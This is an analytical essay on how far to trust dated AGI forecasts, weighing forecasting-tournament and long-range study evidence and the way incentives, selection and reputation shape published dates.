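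Those researchers may still be wrong about when full automation will arrive. But they are in a good position to observe whether AI is already speeding up their own work, though they may exaggerate the effect. Someone could believe much of what insiders say about the present and still expect their next milestone to arrive late.

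## Does accuracy over months predict accuracy over decades?

Suppose someone says AGI will arrive in two years, and most of the smaller predictions they made about AI over the past year came true. How much this should increase our trust in the AGI date depends on why those predictions came true.

The person may simply be a good forecaster who knows the field, weighs evidence carefully and changes their mind at a sensible speed. Such skill exists, at least for near-term questions. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, which showed that tracking people's accuracy can identify those who clearly beat simple baselines. If the same habits help with distant questions, the AGI date deserves more trust.

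Alternatively, the person may have a bias that suited the period. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly has looked perceptive about AI since 2024, perhaps without knowing much about it. A listener can correct for a stable bias, as anyone could have corrected the thesis students' dates by adding three weeks, but only if they know how the error grows with the length of the forecast. If someone's one-year predictions come true three months late, their ten-year predictions might also be three months late, or they might be two and a half years late. Slowing the rest of *AI 2027* to the pace at which its near-term predictions came true assumes the error grows in proportion.

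A person's assumptions may also hold for now and fail later. Suppose two people agree at the end of 2026 that AGI is seven doublings of AI's time horizon away. One expects a doubling every four months throughout, which gives April 2029. The other expects the same pace through 2027 and then, as money or electricity runs short, a doubling every two years, which gives the end of 2035. Their forecasts for 2027 are identical, so even if both turn out to be exactly right about that year, their accuracy gives a listener no reason to prefer either date for AGI.

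How hard a forecast is depends on what is being forecast as well as how far ahead it is. Even two years ahead, AGI is harder to forecast than a test score because AGI, unlike a test, has no fixed marking rules or history of past scores.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament partly to find out whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant future. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts worked on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions would resolve within two or three years and others in 2100. Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams, and could win prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

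By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how the two groups did on AI and climate technology. For AI, the table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | Higher than expected |
| Score on MMLU, questions across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | Higher than expected |
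| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher than expected |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | Reached in July 2025 |
| Price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

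In the same tournament, the forecast dates were too late for AI and too early for green hydrogen and carbon capture. A general rule of moving all technology forecasts later would have improved the climate forecasts and made the AI forecasts worse.

In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate experts less accurate. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, or experts may just tend to expect a lot from their own field. We can't tell which from the AI forecasts alone, but the climate results are a reason to take the second explanation seriously.

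Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant was less accurate than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster can therefore score well largely by expecting little to happen, so a good score is weak evidence of skill at foreseeing something as disruptive as AGI.

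### Good forecasters on both sides

The institute then compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More and less accurate people held similar views about long-run risks, so neither side in the argument over AI risk can cite its near-term record as a reason to believe it.

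This doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless over long periods. The institute compared short-run accuracy with people's *opinions* about the long run, because nobody knows yet how accurate those opinions are. Suppose the right estimate of a risk is 10%. If the good forecasters all say about 10%, while half of the poor ones say 1% and the other half say 19%, both groups average 10%. The correlation between accuracy and opinion is then zero, even though only the good forecasters are right.

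Noise can also hide a real relationship. If people's answers would change when someone asked them again, the observed correlation shrinks according to this formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*a* × *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the reliabilities of the two measurements, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect repeatability. If the true correlation is .4 and both reliabilities are .5, the observed correlation is .2. With 169 people, an observed correlation below about .15 would not be statistically significant.

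Participants' answers about AGI suggest that the noise was considerable. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares forecasts from the tournament with a survey of the same people shortly afterwards. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. The two extra years are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Some superforecasters probably answered differently when asked whether they agreed with a statement than when asked for a probability.

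The tournament's finding also concerns risk more than dates, and someone can expect AGI as early as 2030 and still think it will be safe. The closest evidence on dates is Epoch AI's survey about 2025, in which people who expected AGI early were no more or less accurate over a single year than people who expected it late.

Some critics doubt that the long-run answers should be called forecasts. Nobody could wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on those questions the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The newsletter Predictions argued in 2023 that the results were more like an opinion poll. It also pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, and that movement pays unusual attention to AI risk. Rewarding people for guessing others' answers encourages careful thought if the others are thinking carefully too, but it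 can't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of argument, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. If the participants had seen a good way to infer the distant future from the near future, one side would presumably have been more persuasive.

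The next questions resolve in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median was 1%, and the median of the five AI experts who answered was 9%. If Bostrom does affirm it, the experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome 99% and the experts 91%, a ratio of only 1.09. A single question like this is therefore much stronger evidence for the higher forecast if the event happens than for the lower forecast if it doesn't.

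### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

A few people have made probability forecasts that are now old enough to score. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) revisits forecasts that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. He asked them how likely it was that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked for forecasts on 40 possible border changes and breakaway regions.

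Tetlock and colleagues measured error with the Brier score. For one forecast it is

(*f* − *x*)²

where *f* is the probability the person gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores .01 if it happens and .81 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores .25.

| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
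| Nuclear questions: experts on nuclear weapons | .02 | .03 | .05 |
| Nuclear questions: other forecasters | .03 | .06 | .08 |
| Nuclear questions: always predicting no change | .02 | .10 | .12 |
| Border questions: experts on borders | .06 | .07 | .15 |
| Border questions: other forecasters | .06 | .07 | .15 |
| Border questions: always predicting no change | .10 | .13 | .23 |

The nuclear experts were more accurate than the other forecasters at both five and 25 years. They had given an average chance of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. The other forecasters had given 52% and 13%. Experts on borders were no better than others at forecasting border changes, and errors on those questions grew about 2.5 times as fast as on nuclear ones. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy declines more slowly for people who start out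 more accurate.

That is encouraging for anyone with a good near-term record, but the evidence is weaker than a 25-year span suggests. Only three countries became nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Tetlock had asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years, so there are five cases, and in four of them the country tested a weapon within ten years of the forecast. Someone who correctly gave Pakistan a high chance within ten years also had to give it a high chance within 25, so one good judgment improved both scores. By contrast, four of the nine border changes came after the tenth year, and on borders expertise didn't help at any range. The nuclear experts do deserve credit for the countries they correctly judged unlikely to get nuclear weapons within 25 years.

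Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Participants spent about a minute on each country and answered on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The questions also concerned things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. AI has been changing quickly, so forecasts about it may lose accuracy faster as the time horizon lengthens.

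In 1997, the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, and the result resembles the one from the 2022 tournament.

| Within | Nuclear experts | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody had used one by 2022, so the experts scored better over 10 and 25 years. But the groups gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years, so knowing which group had the better record doesn't change the long-range estimate.

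The experts' lead also depended on events that could have gone differently. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the others (.85 against .73), because they had thought such a war especially unlikely. Someone with a good record on AI could be in the same position if the record comes from years in which investment kept growing and no government stepped in to halt development.

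### Checking a long-range forecast against a short-range one

A listener can check whether a 25-year forecast fits the same person's five-year forecast, even though nobody can score the longer one today. If an event is equally likely in every period, its chances build up over time, as a planner's ten small risks do. A 20% chance every five years gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, over 25 years. In Tetlock's study, most people who gave a chance of at least 10% for the first five years gave chances for the longer periods that were too low by this rule, as if they had stuck close to their first number. The nuclear experts, who were more accurate, also came closest to the rule.

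Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance within five years and a 30% chance within 25. This implies that if the first five years pass without AGI, the chance over the next twenty is only 12.5%, because 1 − 0.7/0.8 = 0.125. That could make sense if they expect investment to collapse after a failure. If they have no such reason, they probably haven't thought much about the later years, and a good record of forecasting next year's benchmarks would not make up for that.

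### Crowds and economists

Forecasting websites have far more data than any tournament, mostly about the near future. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), researchers examined about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, which took from hours to years to resolve. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowds had predicted, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were biased in one direction. Good calibration over a million questions is weak evidence of good calibration on the longest ones, because a large number of questions that ended within days could outweigh a small number that took years. The study also scored crowds, so it doesn't show which individuals to trust.

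AI forecasts made one year ahead have been more accurate than those made two or three years ahead. Epoch AI's respondents were about right on two benchmarks a year away, while the tournament's superforecasters gave the four AI results in the table above an average probability of less than 10%. But the groups were different, and the one-year forecasters answered after ChatGPT had changed people's expectations. A proper test of whether accuracy falls with distance would ask the same people, at the same time, to forecast the same benchmark one, three and ten years ahead.

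Economic forecasters do make short-run and long-run forecasts at the same time. Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2025), in *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?*, studied individual professionals' forecasts of 16 measures of the American economy from 1998 to 2016, including growth, inflation and unemployment. The forecasts ran from the next quarter to between six and 11 years ahead. For each distance, Crump and colleagues ranked the forecasters by how high their forecasts were. For growth, the next-quarter ranking was only weakly correlated with the long-run ranking. Rankings at different long distances were much more alike.

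These rankings compare how *high* people's forecasts were, not how accurate, so they are no evidence that accuracy fails to carry over, though they do suggest why it might. Crump and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that forecasters split the economy into a temporary cycle and a lasting trend. A forecast for next quarter depends largely on the cycle, such as whether a recession has begun, while a forecast ten years ahead depends almost entirely on the trend. So someone can be excellent at reading the cycle without having any special insight into the trend.

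Short-term and long-term AI forecasts differ in a similar way. Next spring's benchmark scores depend on which models companies are about to release and how hard they have worked on those benchmarks, while the arrival date of AGI depends on how long current methods will keep improving and how much AI still lacks. A forecaster with friends at the leading companies could therefore have an excellent record on benchmark scores without having anything useful to add about when AGI will arrive.

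Crump and colleagues also found that when these professionals revised their short-run forecasts, they tended to revise their long-run forecasts too, treating a surprise this quarter as partly a sign that the trend had changed. It is hard to judge how much of a surprise reflects a change in trend, and a survey of AI experts shows people facing the same problem.

### A panel that keeps answering

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts new questions to largely the same people every month, which lets researchers compare their near-term results with their long-range views. The panel is new, so few of its questions have answers yet. One that does is whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median forecast of 60% from 277 experts, and AI solved one about a year later. That forecast's Brier score is .16, better than a coin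 toss. But the score doesn't reflect that the solution came about 14 years before the deadline, so a forecaster can score fairly well while being badly wrong about timing.

The clearest near-term result concerns METR's time horizon. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which meant that AI had made most of the progress expected by the end of the year in under three weeks.

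In the same survey, the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. AGI meant AI on sale that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

These dates are earlier than the forecasts really imply, because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Removing the assumption changes the experts' forecast as follows:

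| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Even odds therefore come in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from two questions.)

The panel's miss on time horizons is some reason to move its AGI date earlier, since a group that underestimates the pace of AI over months may well underestimate it over decades. But correcting the date in proportion to the miss gives an absurd answer. The panel's forecast covered about 255 days, and AI nearly reached the predicted level in 18, roughly 14 times as fast. Dividing the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 by 14 would put AGI less than two years away, based on a single model's result on a single test. Whether a new model arrives the week after a survey opens or the week before the next one is partly luck, which makes an enormous difference over a few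 months but very little over 24 years.

The panelists have also been correcting their own forecasts, so moving their dates again for the same surprises would count those surprises twice. In both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated the impact AI would have by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, bringing it close to the experts'.

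### Following people from deadlines to decades

All of this evidence concerns people forecasting events in the wider world, not their own work. No published study appears to have compared the same people's estimates for their own projects with their long-range forecasts, so nobody knows whether a researcher who finishes papers three weeks late also predicts AGI too early.

The closest test of this question is probably the forecasting tournament described in the University of Waterloo's *The tournament*. Starting in 2022, experts, superforecasters and members of the public made forecasts about public health, war, the economy and climate change one, two and twenty years ahead. They repeated their forecasts in 2023 and 2024. Researchers will be able to compare the same person's accuracy over one or two years with their accuracy over twenty, but not before 2042. The tournament doesn't cover AI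 or the participants' own deadlines.

A study of the missing link would need to do the following:

- Record when people expect to finish real projects of their own, and when they do finish, including the projects they abandon.
- Ask the same people for dates at several distances, with definitions that a stranger could apply ten years later.
- Keep the direction of each error as well as its size, to separate bias from inaccuracy.
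- Cover several technologies, so that one change in the pace of AI doesn't decide every result.
- Include people who build the technology and people who only watch it, since planners and observers tend to err in different ways.

The study would also need to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .2 between lateness on projects and error in forecasts, it would need about 190 people. If half of them drop out over ten years, it would have to start with about 380. Detecting a correlation of .1 would require nearly 800 people still enrolled at the end.

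Some of this could start cheaply, because the expert panel already has hundreds of members who answer every month. Asking them when they expect to finish their current paper or product, and then checking when they do, would measure each person's planning fallacy within a year. Researchers could then see whether those who run latest on their own work also give the earliest dates for AGI. This would show whether the bias that Buehler and colleagues found in students is related to people's AGI forecasts, though not whose forecast is right.

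## What incentives do to published dates

We could find an honest bias by comparing people's AGI forecasts with their own missed deadlines, but we would learn much less if they publish dates they don't believe. Someone who says "AGI in two years" may be saying so to raise money, campaign for a law or defend a reputation.

### Honest error and deliberate misstatement

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) attributes bad project forecasts to delusion, deception or bad luck. Delusion is honest error, including the planning fallacy. Deception is strategic misrepresentation, where forecasters state dates or costs they don't believe so that they can win approval, money or attention. Managers usually blame bad luck, but if luck were the only cause, projects would beat a fair estimate about as often as they missed it.

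It can be hard to tell honest error from deception afterwards. Buehler and colleagues used the Sydney Opera House as their main example of the planning fallacy, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues treat it largely as a case of deception. The state premier, Joe Cahill, published a low budget and told his staff to make so much progress that no successor could stop the building. The architect's son says the published budget was an eighth of the real one. If he is right, the real budget was about half the final cost, and politics explains the rest of the overrun.

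Forecasters are most likely to make honest errors when they rarely learn how their forecasts turned out, and most likely to deceive when they gain from a wrong forecast and know more than their listeners.

| | Quick, clear feedback | Little feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Little to gain from a wrong forecast** | Weather forecasters, who show little bias | Owners of small businesses, a third of whom feel certain of success although over 80% of such ventures fail |
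| **Much to gain** | Makers of computer games, who keep announcing release dates they don't meet | Promoters of railways and of new kinds of chemical plant, whose errors are the largest |

AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody has had feedback on a prediction of when it will. An independent forecaster is therefore like the small business owner, while the head of an AI company is closer to the railway promoter.

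Forecasts for railways and roads show how much incentives can matter. Railways usually compete for grants, so a promoter who forecasts few passengers may lose the money to another city. Highway agencies tend to receive a block of money for roads, so they don't have to compete for each road's funding. In a study of 234 projects, people named deliberately slanted forecasts as a main cause of error for 25% of the railways and none of the roads. This helps explain why rail forecasters usually overestimated passenger numbers, while road forecasters erred in both directions. Practice also explains part of the difference, because planners build more roads than railways.

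The two problems need different remedies. Honest planners can improve their estimates by looking at how similar projects turned out, but deceptive planners may already know this. One British planner told interviewers that planners often know a budget is too low but find it difficult to say so, because a high figure reduces the chance of national funding. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend making such people pay for their errors. Britain's transport department, for example, proposed that local authorities put up at least 10% of a project's cost and cover at least half of any later increase. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also recommend that private lenders risk their own money and that outsiders review the forecasts.

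Reference class forecasting can help a listener with both problems, because it relies on what past projects cost instead of what their promoters said. But a speaker can get around a fixed correction. Suppose everyone knows that listeners multiply AI timelines by 1.5. An honest forecaster will keep saying what they believe, while someone who wants listeners to expect AGI in two years can say "16 months".

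### Who gains from which date

Companies raising money gain from publishing early dates for AGI, because investors will pay more for a share in it if they expect it soon. In October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs to sell shares to the American public for the first time. A month earlier, Randall (2026) had reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that the company was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the core of its business plan as using AI to build better AI. That plan is more attractive if investors expect it to work soon.

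People who set an early date can profit even if it proves wrong. When the company behind the Channel Tunnel sold shares in 1987, it told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen building costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast, but the share price more than tripled in the year and a half before the overruns emerged, so early investors who sold before then made a profit.

Companies also have reasons to prefer later dates. If AGI is two years away, governments have a stronger case for regulating it now. And company heads don't always say what would raise the most money. Huo (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both urged the industry to slow down, and that OpenAI would delay its share sale.

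Safety campaigners gain from early dates because a danger expected next year is more urgent than one expected in 2060. In a November 2026 post, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. People who sincerely expected such a system in 2027 and thought it dangerous would also want a pause, so the post doesn't show that Lifland and colleagues chose the date to support one.

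The same group had also published later dates in 2025, which weakened the case for urgency and brought unwelcome headlines such as the Guardian's "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The group replied in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the news articles contained substantial errors, but it did not withdraw the later dates. Campaigners also have a long-term reason not to exaggerate, because people may stop listening if 2027 passes without incident.

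Critics such as Gary Marcus and Rodney Brooks are known for doubting AI companies' claims, and would lose some of that reputation if they announced that AGI was near. They also risk less by predicting late dates, because anyone who says AGI won't arrive this year has been right every year so far. But Brooks scores his predictions publicly every January and Marcus has offered large bets, which makes self-serving forecasts harder for them to sustain.

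### People who joined because they expected success

A group's dates can be too early even if every member is honest and has nothing to gain. Suppose 100 equally well-informed students consider a career in AGI research. They are split evenly between thinking AGI is 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years away, so their average is 30 years. If only those who said 10 or 20 join the field, the average within the field is 15 years.

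AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looks for this effect in the collection of predictions that Armstrong and Sotala used. The median AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap at about five years between the people in each group who gave the earliest dates, and at least 60 years between those who gave the latest.

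Published dates also depend on who speaks in public. AGI researchers were a small part of the field, yet they made 13 of the collection's 41 statements since 2000, almost as many as the 16 from all other AI researchers. A reader who averages published dates therefore gives AGI researchers far more weight than their share of the field justifies.

AI Impacts concludes that published forecasts are probably too early, perhaps by decades, but warns that people who work on AGI may expect it sooner because they know more about it. In the example of the students, averaging all 100 answers makes sense only because all the students were equally well informed. If the 40 who joined had seen better evidence, their estimate of 15 years would be better.

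*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) similarly notes that AI researchers in general are familiar with the technology, which helps them make educated guesses about its future, but that their expertise is in research. Ordinary AI researchers have badly underestimated progress since 2022, which gives some support to the expertise explanation and makes their later dates a doubtful standard for judging AGI researchers.

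The two-decade gap is also not a useful correction for "AGI in two years". It comes from a period when the typical forecast put AGI decades away, and adding 20 years to every AGI researcher's date would assume that expertise explains none of the gap.

### What a motivated claim is worth

A listener can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to decide how much a claim should count. Suppose the listener gives a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2028, and then hears someone say that it will. Let *p* be the listener's starting probability, *a* the chance that the speaker would say "soon" if AGI really were coming by then, and *b* the chance that they would say it if AGI were not. The new probability is

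*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The percentages below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for any real speaker.

| | Says "soon" if true | Says "soon" if false | Listener's probability after "soon" | After "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker with a strong motive | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| Speaker with little motive | 70% | 20% | 60% | 14% |

When the speaker has a strong motive, the claim raises the listener's probability from 30% to only (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 34%, because this speaker would probably have said "soon" even if it were false. The other speaker says "soon" much less often when it is false, so the same claim doubles the listener's probability.

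Even the motivated speaker's claim doesn't push the probability below 30%. Someone who becomes *less* inclined to believe AGI is two years away after hearing a company head predict it is making a mistake, unless company heads say "soon" more often when it is false than when it is true. The planning fallacy is a reason to move the predicted date, while a motive is a reason to give the claim less weight and rely more on other evidence.

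The last column shows why it matters when people speak against their own interests. If the speaker with a strong motive says "not soon", the listener's probability falls to 10%, lower than if the other speaker said it.

Hearing the same claim from more people doesn't necessarily make it much more credible. If ten people with the strong motive all said "soon", and their statements were independent, the listener's probability would rise to about 70%. But heads of AI companies see much of the same evidence and compete for the same investors, so the tenth statement adds little evidence beyond the first.

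A speaker's claim can also be weak evidence because the speaker doesn't know the answer. A neutral speaker who is guessing would say "soon" equally often whether it was true or false, so the listener's estimate would stay at 30%. The figures *a* and *b* therefore depend on the speaker's knowledge as well as honesty, and a poorly informed neutral observer can be less useful than a well-informed company head.

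### Cheap talk

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that listeners can't check and that carry no penalty for the speaker if false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and, at the other, claims that listeners can verify, where a speaker can keep quiet but can't lie. A date for AGI given in an interview is close to cheap talk. Claims in a share filing are riskier, because American executives can face criminal penalties for misleading shareholders about financial projections.

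Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled how much a better-informed speaker can convey when the listener knows that their interests differ. Suppose a company knows when AGI will arrive, while investors know only that it is equally likely to come at any time in the next 20 years. The company wants investors to plan for a date two years earlier than the true one. If investors believed exact dates, the company would always name one two years too early, so investors learn not to believe them.

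In the simplest version of the model, where each side's loss grows with the square of the error, the company can credibly say only whether AGI will come within 14 years or later than that. Investors who hear "within 14 years" plan for the middle of that range, year 7. Those who hear "later" plan for year 17. If the true answer is exactly 14, the company would like investors to plan for year 12, which is equally far from 7 and 17, so both messages are equally good for it. It prefers to say "within 14 years" if the true date is earlier and "later" if the true date is later, so it has no reason to lie.

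If the company wanted investors to plan for a date five or more years too early, they would learn nothing from what it said. At the extremes, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, and listeners learn nothing if the two sides' interests are directly opposed.

Real companies don't know when AGI will arrive, and investors don't know exactly how large a company's bias is. Still, the model shows that a claim can carry some information even when a conflict of interest makes its precise date worthless. A skeptical listener might reasonably take "two years" from a company head to mean "fairly soon".

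### Forecasters with a reputation to protect

People with no money at stake may still want to look well informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, analyzed what this does to forecasts. An honest forecast combines the forecaster's own evidence with what everyone already believes:

forecast = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *m*.

Here *s* is the date the forecaster's own evidence suggests, *m* is the general view, and *w* is the weight that evidence deserves. If most people expect AGI in 10 years, the forecaster's evidence points to 4, and the two deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 7 years.

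Suppose the general view is that AGI is 10 years away, and a forecaster whose own evidence points to 4 years weighs the two equally and reaches a best guess of 7. An audience that expects honesty can infer from a forecast of 7 that the evidence pointed to 4. But if AGI did arrive in about 7 years, as the forecaster expects, evidence pointing to 7 would look more accurate. To appear to have had that evidence, the forecaster has to say 8.5, halfway between 7 and 10. Concern for reputation therefore pulls forecasts towards the general view. In the model, audiences eventually allow for this, and the lasting result is that forecasts become vaguer, with no consistent bias.

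A contest with a single winner has the opposite effect. If AGI arrives in 10 years, many people will share the credit, but if it arrives in five, the few who predicted that will get all of it. A forecaster who honestly expects AGI in seven years therefore gains by naming an earlier date, and one whose evidence points beyond 10 years gains by naming a later one. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that studies of professional forecasters fit the contest model better. If public debate about AI also rewards the boldest correct forecast, very early and very late dates will both be somewhat exaggerated.

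*Professional Advice*, by Ottaviani and Sørensen, presents a related model in which experts who care about looking well informed can credibly convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength. A listener can learn that such an expert expects AGI sooner than most people do, but not how much sooner.

People are more honest than these models assume. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, describes a laboratory experiment in which some participants made reports and others judged how well informed they were. Reporters often told the truth even when another answer would have served them better. The judges also treated accuracy as a sign of honesty and overreacted to it, which gave reporters less reason to mislead them.

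### When guessing at motives goes wrong

Listeners can easily think of a motive for almost any date. They can say that a company head who predicts AGI soon wants investors, or that one who thinks it is far away wants to avoid regulation. They can use such explanations to dismiss whichever claims they already disliked.

Anthropic has faced opposite accusations about its warnings of danger. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), critics accuse it of "doom marketing", which means making its products sound impressive by calling them dangerous. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its share filing cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger to make Anthropic look like a normal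 company.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that warnings about AI are not marketing. Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Many researchers with no stake in an AI company are worried too, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence that the published dates are, because someone who has sincerely feared AGI for years can still give an earlier date for it when raising money.

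Motives were also a poor guide to accuracy in Todd's comparison of recent forecasts. The heads of AI companies had the most to gain from early dates, but their forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters and the public. A listener who ignored company heads because of their motives and trusted everyone else would have done worse.

These are good reasons not to guess at what someone privately thinks, but a listener can still look at what people say and do when they have something to lose. Alexander points out that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* group, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI when he left, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he believes his warnings, but not that his dates are right.

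Spending is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, over five times the $141 billion it has raised. A company that expected little progress would be unwise to promise so much, but much of the money will come from investors and customers, and the company could recover the cost without AGI if people keep buying today's kind of AI.

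A bet is more specific, but it is good evidence of what the speaker believes only if the stake is large compared with what they gain from the claim. For a company worth $2 trillion, a 1% rise in the share price is worth $20 billion, so its head could lose almost any bet and still come out ahead. A $10,000 bet is much better evidence of what an ordinary researcher believes. People who expect AGI to make money worthless, or to kill everyone, have little reason to accept a bet that pays them only after it arrives. A skeptic can solve this by paying them now and collecting a larger sum later if AGI hasn't arrived.

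Past forecasts are often the best evidence, because a listener can score them without knowing why they were wrong. Musk's record is a reason to doubt his next date whether or not he believed the earlier ones. His motive matters mainly for judging whether he will improve. A forecaster who profited from early dates has a reason to keep giving them, so he is less likely to improve than one who made honest mistakes.

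## How to adjust a claim, step by step

A listener who wants to adjust a claim such as "AGI in two years" can work through these steps:

1. Fix the milestone, and write down how someone would judge whether AI had reached it.
2. Find out whether the date is a mode, a median or a target.
3. Decide whether the speaker is closer to a planner or to an observer.
4. Choose two or more reference classes.
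5. Correct the middle date.
6. Set the width of the range.
7. Leave some probability for "much later or never".
8. Record the result so that somebody can score it.

### What exactly is the claim?

A small change in the milestone can move a date further than any correction for bias. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the dates for tasks and occupations were still far apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a median of 2047 for AI being able to do every task, which AI Impacts calls "high-level machine intelligence", and 2116 for every occupation, or "full automation of labor".

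Both questions also ask when machines *could* do the work, but employers may take many more years to use them. A listener might count "AGI in two years" as correct if, within two years, AI does at least 45 of 50 office jobs picked by an outside evaluator as well as the people who hold them.

The next step is to ask what probability the speaker gives the date. Astral Codex Ten suggested treating *AI 2027* as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast. A target may come with no probability, because managers sometimes choose a demanding date to make people hurry. If a planner won't give a probability, 30% is a rough starting point, because about that share of the thesis students met their own best estimates.

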